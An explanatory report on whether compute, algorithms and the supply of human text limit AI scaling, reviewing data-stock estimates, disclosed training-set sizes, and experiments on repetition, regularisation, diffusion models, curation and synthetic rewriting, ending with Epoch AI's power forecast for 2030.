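If the most valuable methods work only at large scale, a developer with little compute cannot make up for the shortage with better algorithms alone. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reviewed well-known inventions and classed each as compute-dependent or compute-independent. They estimated from published results that the Transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts a 7- to 11-fold gain, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent inventions gave much smaller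 gains, about 1.7-fold each for rotary position encoding and layer normalisation.

They then tested some of these inventions in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent changes together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one, so the benefit varied with scale. Two compute-dependent changes to the attention mechanism made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one's efficiency roughly unchanged. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the changes help at larger scales. The results are also inconsistent. The larger model reached a lower final loss with sparse attention, one of the two changes, than without it. By the study's own definition that should count as a gain, yet Sanderson and colleagues report a slight drop in efficiency.

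Henry Josephson, one of the study's co-authors, argues in a guest article for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), that developers therefore need large amounts of compute to find and confirm the best methods as well as to use them. A method that looks useless in a small model may be important in a large one. Conversely, Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

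The researcher Tom Davidson objects that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations do frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100 chips. Reflection AI's ladder partly supports both arguments. Its engineers train models of every size on the same number of tokens per parameter, so compute rises with the square of model size. A test at 6 billion parameters therefore takes about a fifteenth of the final model's compute. The company can judge an idea without a full-sized run, but it still needs far more compute than most academic researchers have.

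Evidence from existing models also suggests that compute drives most of the progress at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most of the improvement in the best models to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, and finds that better methods help most in models below the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress as well.

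DeepSeek-V3 is the usual counterexample. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it under American export controls in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million chip-hours on faster chips and performed no better. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that restricting hardware cannot stop progress altogether. But DeepSeek still had thousands of advanced chips, and their study classes several of the methods it used, such as mixture-of-experts, as compute-dependent.

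A developer with a fixed amount of compute could also look for gains in data. Ho suggests that AI systems might speed up their own improvement just by building better tasks for reinforcement learning. One objection is that AI systems would need millions of examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow runaway improvement but not prevent it.

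Scale-dependence might even be a reason to expect faster progress at fixed compute. Forethought's paper on scale-dependent algorithms suggests that every increase in compute makes a new set of inventions worth finding. If compute stopped growing at a level far above today's, researchers might still have many of these inventions left to find, and the slow past progress of small models would be a poor guide to how many. The paper doesn't estimate the number, so this is more a reason for uncertainty than evidence of fast progress.

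If the supply of new chips stopped, the largest training runs could still grow for a while. OpenAI used less than a tenth of its research and training compute for final runs in 2024. A company in that position could train considerably larger models on the chips it already had, and benefit from scale-dependent methods for some time, but it would have to give up some of the experiments it uses to find new methods.

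## Estimates of how much usable text exists

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal run with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute needs about 41 trillion tokens. Training experiments can't show whether that much good text exists, so researchers have tried to estimate the supply. The standard estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), whose paper for Epoch AI, *Will we run out of data?*, puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, they expected language models to use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

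### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues used the size of Google's index as a proxy. They measured how common 100 different words are in a large sample of clean web text, then looked up how many results Google reports for each. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is crude, since Google's programming interface, which they used, reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same words.

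They took the length of an average page from Common Crawl, about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and counted four bytes to a token:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

As a check, they also estimated how much text people produce. Internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling that figure by the number of users in each earlier year and adding up the years gives 3,100 trillion tokens. This total is an upper bound because it includes text that search engines cannot reach.

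Common Crawl may understate the length of pages because it cuts off files above a size limit. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) examined a large collection of PDFs from the web and found that Common Crawl had cut off 23% of them, which held 63% of the collection's text. Common Crawl raised the limit in March 2025, but files above the new limit still hold 30% of the text. These figures cover only PDFs, though long documents are often the text developers most want.

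### Adjusting for quality and repetition

Much of the text on the web is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues had no agreed measure of quality, so they looked at how much text developers can discard before models get worse. In one study they cite, models did best when developers kept only about 10% of the original Common Crawl text, and using the rest was no better than repeating that 10%. Other filters had worked well while removing far less. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10% to 40% of web text is usable.

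They then allowed for several passes through the same text. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues had suggested that repetition can make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes. The middle of each range gives:

510 trillion × 20% × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

Supply and demand also meet at this dataset size in the paper's projections. The headline figure of 300 trillion is a little lower, but the difference is small compared with the width of the interval.

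The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens includes an allowance for repetition. Without it, the same calculation gives about 100 trillion. The discount for quality may be too steep for very large models, since Mohri and colleagues found that such models gain less from filtering.

### When demand reaches the stock

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. One projection continues the historical growth of language datasets, 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, and putting this into C ≈ 6ND gives:

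D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimated compute of Grok 4, requires √(20 × 10^27/6), or about 58 trillion tokens, for a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. Data requirements grow as the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, demand for tokens grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year. At that rate, demand would take about two years to grow 5.2-fold and reach the stock of 300 trillion tokens. If compute had stayed on trend after Grok 4, the first run of 10^27 FLOP would have come around the end of 2025 and the stock would run out around the end of 2027, close to the published median.

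How soon training runs use up the stock depends less on its size than on how fast compute grows. With a stock of 100 trillion tokens, the two years become eight months, and with 1,000 trillion they become three and a half years. If the compute used in the largest runs only doubled every year, reaching 300 trillion tokens would take nearly five years.

Developers can also run out of text sooner if they overtrain, because they use the same compute budget to train a smaller model on more tokens. The table repeats the calculation for different ratios.

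| Tokens per parameter | Tokens needed at 10^27 FLOP | Compute at which a run needs 300 trillion tokens | Time from 10^27 FLOP, at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 58 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2 years |
| 100 (5 times overtrained) | 129 trillion | 5.4 × 10^27 | 1 year |
| 200 (10 times overtrained) | 183 trillion | 2.7 × 10^27 | 7 months |
| 2,000 (100 times overtrained) | 577 trillion | 2.7 × 10^26 | already passed |

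Overtraining models fivefold uses up the stock of text at a fifth of the compute, which is one year earlier when compute grows fivefold a year. Villalobos and colleagues got similar dates from their full model, 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for hundredfold. They also calculated that the most profitable amount of overtraining for a developer ranges from almost none to a hundredfold, depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. In practice, developers overtrain small models most. Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 nearly a hundredfold, but the 70-billion version only about tenfold.

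Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts designs, can raise demand in the same way. Villalobos and colleagues leave them out, and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, activates 22 billion of them at a time and trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is about 150 tokens per parameter overall, but more than 1,600 per active parameter, and only active parameters use compute. A run of 10^27 FLOP with the same proportions would need about 520 trillion tokens, more than the effective stock. With 20 tokens per parameter overall and a tenth of the parameters active at a time, the run would need 183 trillion tokens, the same as a dense model overtrained tenfold.

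### Checking the forecasts against disclosed datasets

An earlier version of the forecast has already failed. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality language data before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality data between 2030 and 2050. Based on a poll of colleagues, they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at about 20%. They had assumed that good text was about half web pages and half books, papers and other curated sources, which gave a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold, and allowing for repeated training on the same text raised it by another factor of two to five. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 50% more than the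 2022 estimate of the entire stock.

The 2024 version is still Epoch AI's current estimate, and Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index repeats its range of dates. The table shows some of the larger datasets that developers have disclosed. Most are from Epoch AI's list, which ends in August 2025.

| Model | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
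| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | about 15 trillion, including images |

At 2.4-fold annual growth, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have become 36 trillion a year later, which is the number Alibaba used for Qwen3. The same trend implies about 150 trillion by the end of 2026, and none of these later models comes close. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, but it seems to have inferred that number from the model's compute. The largest disclosed dataset is about an eighth of the effective stock.

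The missing training data figures matter most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that withhold them. Alibaba has also become less open. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), a Chinese study of training data, found no total for Alibaba's Qwen3.8, so it used Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens as a rough scale.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the official form asks only for a size band. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest band. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5 in the same band, as does the summary for SmolLM3, an open model with just 3 billion parameters, trained on about 11 trillion tokens before post-training. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data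 Record* compares 11 such summaries, only one of which gives a precise figure. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that have none but should, in the lab's judgment. California has a similar law, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings under it were also general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

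The public record therefore doesn't show whether a frontier developer has used 40 trillion tokens or 200 trillion, but several developers built competitive models in 2025 and 2026 without the growth that the forecast assumed.

### "Peak data" and the data wall

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the world had reached "peak data". Elon Musk soon went further, claiming that AI had exhausted all human training data. *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a September 2026 forum talk by Yang Hongxia, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. She said that scaling laws still hold but that people discuss them less because developers have run out of crawlable public data.

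These claims and Epoch AI's estimate could both be roughly right, though they seem to conflict. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl, the archive most developers start from, contains 130 trillion tokens. If 10–40% of those are usable, that leaves 13–52 trillion, and the larger disclosed datasets fall within that range. A developer could have used most of the usable text in Common Crawl, the easiest source, and still have left much of the wider web unused.

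The argument for a "data wall" has four premises: the stock of human text is finite, demand grows faster than the stock, access to it is becoming more restricted, and nothing can replace it. If all four hold, pre-training must eventually stop improving for lack of data. In 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated a 10% chance that scaling would stagnate because of insufficient data.

The stock of text is finite, but better filtering made the usable part several times larger between 2022 and 2024, and could do so again. New writing helps less. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year, and doubling that rate for a decade would offset only about one year of growth in demand. AI also writes much of the new text, including more than half of newly published online articles from January 2025, according to an analysis by the company Graphite that Stanford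 HAI cites. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

The premise about demand is weaker, because developers choose how much text to use. When text runs short, they can stop overtraining, or they can "undertrain" by making models larger without adding data. Suppose a developer has used 300 trillion tokens on a compute-optimal model and puts all further compute into size. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the next tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by 30%, compared with 34% if there were more text. The one after that cuts it by 19%, and the third by 11%. Even an infinitely large model would cut the original reducible loss by only a little more than half. Villalobos and colleagues reach a similar result, and estimate that undertraining could keep progress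 going, at a slowing rate, for three to six years. In this model, running out of text seems to slow progress gradually rather than stop it abruptly, although larger models would also cost more to run.

Access to web text seems to be getting more restricted. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and OpenAI and Anthropic say that their crawlers follow it and do not bypass paywalls. OpenAI says it also takes steps to apply these opt-outs to public datasets that others collected, so a new block may also exclude text collected earlier. According to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, publishers block AI crawlers because the traffic overloads some sites and because chatbots answer questions without sending readers to the source. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments.

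Developers often have to pay for access to closed text. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to license its content to Amazon for training, and Meta was reportedly negotiating with other news organisations. Anthropic's summary lists commercially licensed datasets and physical texts the company acquired. Villalobos and colleagues made no deduction for legal or technical restrictions, so the amount of text developers can get must be smaller than their estimate. It is hard to tell how much smaller, partly because no company names the sites it crawls, as AIAL noted in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

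Private text is the largest potential substitute for public text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, since demand more than doubles every year. They also doubt that anyone could use it all, because training on private messages would be a grave violation of privacy, the text is probably worse than ordinary web pages, and competing companies own different parts of it.

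They estimate that images are worth 300 trillion tokens of text and video 1,350 trillion, counting each picture or second of video as about 30 tokens. The figure of 30 is little more than a guess, halfway on a logarithmic scale between a measurement of about 3 and the hundreds of tokens that image models use. It may be too high for video, because most of the useful information could be in the speech. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-6 Astra learned from audio and video partly through transcripts.

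OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for sharing private data, rejects the idea of peak data. It estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of the world's data, and that more than 180 zettabytes (180 billion terabytes) remain unused in companies, governments and people's devices. That figure includes data of every kind, and the number of bytes is a poor guide to how much text there is. Even in the PDF collection, files cut short by the old size limit lost 82% of their bytes, largely because images and fonts take up so much space.

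OpenMined's stronger point is that AI products generate new data. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt were 50 tokens long, a year's prompts would total about 46 trillion tokens, more than Qwen3's entire dataset, though many would be near-duplicates. OpenAI says it may train on consumer conversations unless users opt out, and Anthropic uses the chats of people who allow it. Both also train on synthetic data. Experiments are needed to determine whether synthetic data or more repetition can make up for missing human text, and how useful the tasks are that developers now build for reinforcement learning.

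## Experiments on training with limited or synthetic data

A developer who runs short of new human text can train on the old text again, select text more carefully, or generate more with a model. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but mostly with far less compute than frontier developers use. The largest runs used roughly 10^22 FLOP, about a fifty-thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Many of the most striking results come from models with about a billion parameters or fewer, which researchers trained on limited text to simulate a shortage.

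### How much a repeated token is worth

Most early large language models were trained on a single pass through their text, and some researchers advised against any repetition. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by training more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their largest model, trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained on one pass through 178 billion.

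To describe how the value of repetition fades, they replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, effective number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes over them after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. The second pass is worth 97% of a pass through new text, and each later pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

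| Passes | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 × U | 8% |
| No limit | 16 × U | 0% |

The data a compute-optimal run needs grows only as the square root of its compute, so training on the same data four times, with little loss in performance, allows 16 times the compute of a single pass. That is a little under two years of growth at fivefold a year. However, the estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the effective stock of data already allows for similar repetition.

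The formula has a serious flaw because it allows loss to flatten but never rise. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times starts to overfit, which means it memorises that text and gets worse at predicting new text. In some of Muennighoff's runs, including those with 44 passes, loss rose partway through training.

### Stronger regularisation

Muennighoff and colleagues expected that better regularisation (methods that discourage memorisation) could prevent this. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that it largely does. They asked how to get the best model from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, too many passes over the data made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

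The remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that a model keeps only the patterns that training repeatedly reinforces. Developers usually set it to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times as much. When they tuned it for each model size, loss fell steadily as the models grew.

Kim and colleagues gained more by training several models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the text, then averaging their predictions. The ordinary recipe reached a loss of 3.75 at best. By extrapolation, they put the loss at 3.43 for an infinitely large, well-regularised model and 3.17 for an unlimited number of such models. They estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. Their best real ensemble, of five models, performed as well as the ordinary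 recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Running many models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but they distilled an eight-model ensemble into a single model the size of one member and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

Kim and colleagues also continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, which is probably too generous because the 73-billion-token run used its original settings. Reducing the batch size alone had raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

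The fitted curves imply that the fivefold gain would hold with more text, but the experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's dataset. If the gain did hold, it would come on top of the gains from ordinary repetition and, with compute growing fivefold a year, would postpone a shortage of text by about two years.

### Larger models or more passes

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a formula that allows loss to rise. Its simplest version is:

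L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula, with every repeated token counted as new. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, with its strength set by P. It grows with the number of repeated passes and the number of parameters per unique token.

This changes the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute. Training compute is 6 × N × U × (1 + R), so once C and U are fixed, N × (1 + R) is a constant, K = C/(6U). It follows that R × N = K − N, and the penalty becomes:

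P × (K − N)/U

A larger model that makes correspondingly fewer passes therefore overfits less. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by using three scaling laws to choose a model size and number of passes for 2 × 10^19 FLOP and 500 million unique tokens, then training a model for each choice. For their own law, they used a more flexible version of the formula, in which the penalty grows as the number of repeated passes to the power 1.7. The penalties and predicted losses below are calculated from that version, with its published coefficients.

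| Law behind the choice | Parameters | Passes | Size term | Data term | Penalty | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 3.05 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 2.98 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 2.92 | 2.88 |

The model that made three passes predicted text clearly better than the other two, but the simple formula predicts nearly equal losses for all three, between 2.95 and 2.98. Extra compute could even make a model worse. The Chinchilla-optimal model for half the compute was smaller and made eight passes, and it predicted text better than the Chinchilla-optimal model in the table.

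Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, increasing the number of passes faster than the number of parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the coefficients of the underlying Chinchilla formula. The coefficients Muennighoff's team used came from DeepMind's runs and explained only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass runs. Coefficients fitted to those single-pass runs explained 99% and reversed the advice. This criticism of the fit is convincing, but Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice directly, with 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP and 25 billion different tokens. Their model had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommended, and it reached a lower loss. Lovelace's tests used hundreds of times less compute, so it is still unclear whether to prioritize parameters or passes in larger runs.

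The answer also depends on weight decay. Raising it to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, although it made single-pass training slightly worse. With 250 million tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the optimum under Lovelace's formula was 3 billion parameters and two passes at ordinary weight decay, but 1 billion parameters and six passes at the higher setting. The second model was much better, with a perplexity of 20.3 compared with 23.1 for the first.

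Bryant and Liu are more favourable to repetition and recommend smaller datasets and more passes as data becomes more expensive. In their formula, overfitting depends on the size of the model and the amount of unique text, but not on the number of passes. One reason is that they record the lowest loss during a run, while Lovelace and colleagues record the final loss. A developer who stops training when loss begins to rise avoids part of the penalty.

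For a frontier developer, the penalty is probably still small. A compute-optimal model that makes four passes over its data has about 0.2 parameters per unique token, compared with 1.4 to 4.4 for the models in the table. The size of P is also uncertain. Lovelace and colleagues got a value only an eighth as large when they fitted the simple formula to Muennighoff's runs instead of their own.

### Diffusion models

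A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a new prediction task from the same document every time.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) claims that diffusion models get more than three times as much out of limited text as ordinary language models do. The team trained billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, varying how many of those were unique. A diffusion model trained on half a billion unique tokens, repeated 192 times, did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion unique tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, estimates that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100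 passes through a trillion tokens before its loss rose. This extrapolates far beyond the team's own runs. By the 6 × N × D rule, that much training would take 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute.

But diffusion models learn more slowly than ordinary ones. In a single pass over the data, the compute-optimal diffusion model needs two to five times as much data as an ordinary model with the same compute budget. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) cites an analysis in which diffusion needed up to 16 times as much compute as an ordinary model. A developer with plenty of text would do better with an ordinary model.

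When text is scarce, the advantage of diffusion models over ordinary language models looks much smaller if the ordinary models are well regularised. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 100 million different tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay for both, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two were roughly level.

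*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes most of diffusion's benefit to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models with enough regularisation can match or beat diffusion models. Xu and colleagues then added hidden-token exercises to the training of ordinary models that already had strong weight decay. This helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, which is useful but far less than threefold. They also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, whereas the Chinchilla formula implies that it hurts all sizes equally.

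### Curation

Developers usually remove duplicates before they decide what to repeat. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of three trillion tokens, shows how repetitive the web is. Removing pages with the same address eliminated 53% of the web documents, and removing exact copies eliminated 15% of the rest. A last step removed 19% of paragraphs, including notes that appear under every article by the same author. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) also removes near-copies and long strings that recur across pages. After exact copies were removed, 12.7 billion documents remained.

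Deduplicating a dataset before training lets a developer choose which text to repeat. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that pages with no copies tend to be of lower quality, as do the most heavily copied ones, so removing every duplicate can increase the share of bad text. Repeating documents according to the estimated quality of their group generally gave a strong improvement. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly with noisy collections, and that mixing in computer code could double the effective amount of text, even when models were tested on ordinary language.

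Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index makes a much bolder claim for curation. It reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, "through pruning, deduplication, and curation alone." "Comparably" overstates the result on the one benchmark the Index charts, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. A model labelled "OLMo 3" scores 78.1% there and Grok 4 scores 92.7%, so the smaller model got three times as many answers wrong.

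The comparison also can't isolate the effect of curation, because the two models came from different developers and differ in architecture, training compute and post-training as well as data. The Think models are reasoning models, which gives them a particular advantage in competition mathematics. To measure the effect of curation, researchers have to train the same model on different text with the same compute. Patel and Han did this, but only at small scale.

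### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate when each generation learns only from the output of the one before. This happens mainly because a model's output is a finite sample of what it could have written, so some rare expressions and facts will be missing by chance. Later models then cannot learn them.

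Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and each model writes a million documents to train the next. The chance that the fact is missing from the first batch is (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 37%. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training text, the chance that the fact has vanished after ten generations is about 84%. The text becomes steadily more uniform as rare facts disappear and common ones survive. Real models are also imperfect, and each one passes its own errors on to the next.

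The argument assumes that developers throw away the human text. If they keep it, the rare fact stays in the training data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), proving for a simple linear model that error keeps growing if synthetic data replaces the earlier data, but stays below a fixed limit if synthetic data is added to it. In Shumailov's own tests, keeping a tenth of the original text also greatly reduced the damage.

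Developers want synthetic text to improve a model, not just to avoid causing collapse, and Kim and colleagues found that it can. They had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the 200 million tokens used to train the first. The new model was clearly better, even though the first had learned only from the original text. One theory is that the new model combines what the first learned with what it learns itself, much as an ensemble does.

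### Rewriting web text

Developers now produce most synthetic text for pre-training by asking a model to rewrite web pages, for example in the style of an encyclopaedia, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Each new document starts from something a person wrote, which gives some protection against the loss of variety that causes model collapse.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. In one, using a model with 1.8 billion parameters to rewrite text gave most of the benefit of using one with 7 billion. In another, with more than a thousand models, the best mixtures contained about 30% rewritten text, and rewritten text alone was worse than the original text. None of the earlier scaling studies counted the compute used for rewriting.

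Roberts and colleagues count the compute used for rewriting. A rewriter with M parameters uses about 2M FLOP to read each token and another 2M to write its replacement, while training a model with N parameters on that token takes 6N. Their rewriter, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters. For a model with 200 million parameters, rewriting a token takes nearly six times as much compute as training on it, but for one with 22 billion, it takes only 5% as much. This helps explain why the best share of rewritten text rose with compute. It was under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and their scaling law predicted 32% at 10^22.

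They tested the prediction by training four 22-billion-parameter models on data containing 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewritten text. The 32% model had the lowest average loss on a varied collection of text, at 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on human text. Bits per byte is a measure that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The result also contradicts an earlier projection that paraphrasing would stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

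The 32% model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, though the rewriter was slightly ahead on average. A model can therefore surpass the rewriter whose text it learns from. But some of the gain probably came from the rewriter's own knowledge. SmolLM2's training data included a lot of code, which the human text in the experiment mostly lacked, and the programming source accounts for a third of the average improvement. On C4, a standard collection of web pages, the rewritten text made almost no difference.

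A frontier developer can't rely on a more knowledgeable rewriter, because its next model is supposed to be better than any that exists. Roberts and colleagues imitated this situation with a fixed set of 5 billion human tokens and a rewriter of the same size as the final model, trained on the same tokens. They showed the rewriter only a thousand examples from a stronger model. Rewriting the human text still beat repeating it at every model size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes to 71% with enough for 24. The models trained only on human text overfitted after about three passes, whereas Kim's regularised models did best with 8 to 16. Stronger regularisation might therefore narrow the gap between rewriting and repetition, as it did for diffusion.

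Stanford HAI's AI Index finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of human text in pre-training. It reports that mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training five- to tenfold, but that the final results don't surpass those from real data. It also reports that purely synthetic training has worked only for small models and narrow tasks. The newer experiments weaken the claim that mixtures don't surpass real data, because Roberts's 32% mixture beat fresh human text at equal compute, and other mixtures beat repeated human text when the supply of human text was fixed.

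These experiments don't overturn the main conclusion. To show that rewriting fully replaces missing text, Roberts and colleagues would have needed a model trained with rewritten text to match one trained on as much fresh text as it could use. In the fixed-supply experiments, they compared rewriting only with repetition. Rewriting also helped less when they started from DCLM, another filtered web collection, and they take this as a sign that high-quality human text benefits less from rewriting. Leading developers already filter their text heavily, so they may gain less too. The fixed-supply experiments, which are closest to a frontier developer's situation, stopped at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

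## Forecasts of the supply of chips, power and money

A developer with enough text still needs chips, electricity to run them and money to pay for both. To forecast whether these will hold back training, researchers estimate how much of each will exist in a given year, how much of that supply one developer could use in a single training run, and how many operations that amount would allow. The input that allows the fewest operations determines the size of the largest feasible run.

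### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) applied this method to power, chips, data and latency. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Training compute would reach that level by then if it grew fourfold a year.

The power estimate shows how the method works. Each of the 16,000 H100 chips that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model draws 700 watts, or 1,700 with its share of cooling, networking and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The run forecast for 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to save another factor of 2, and runs to last three times as long:

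27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

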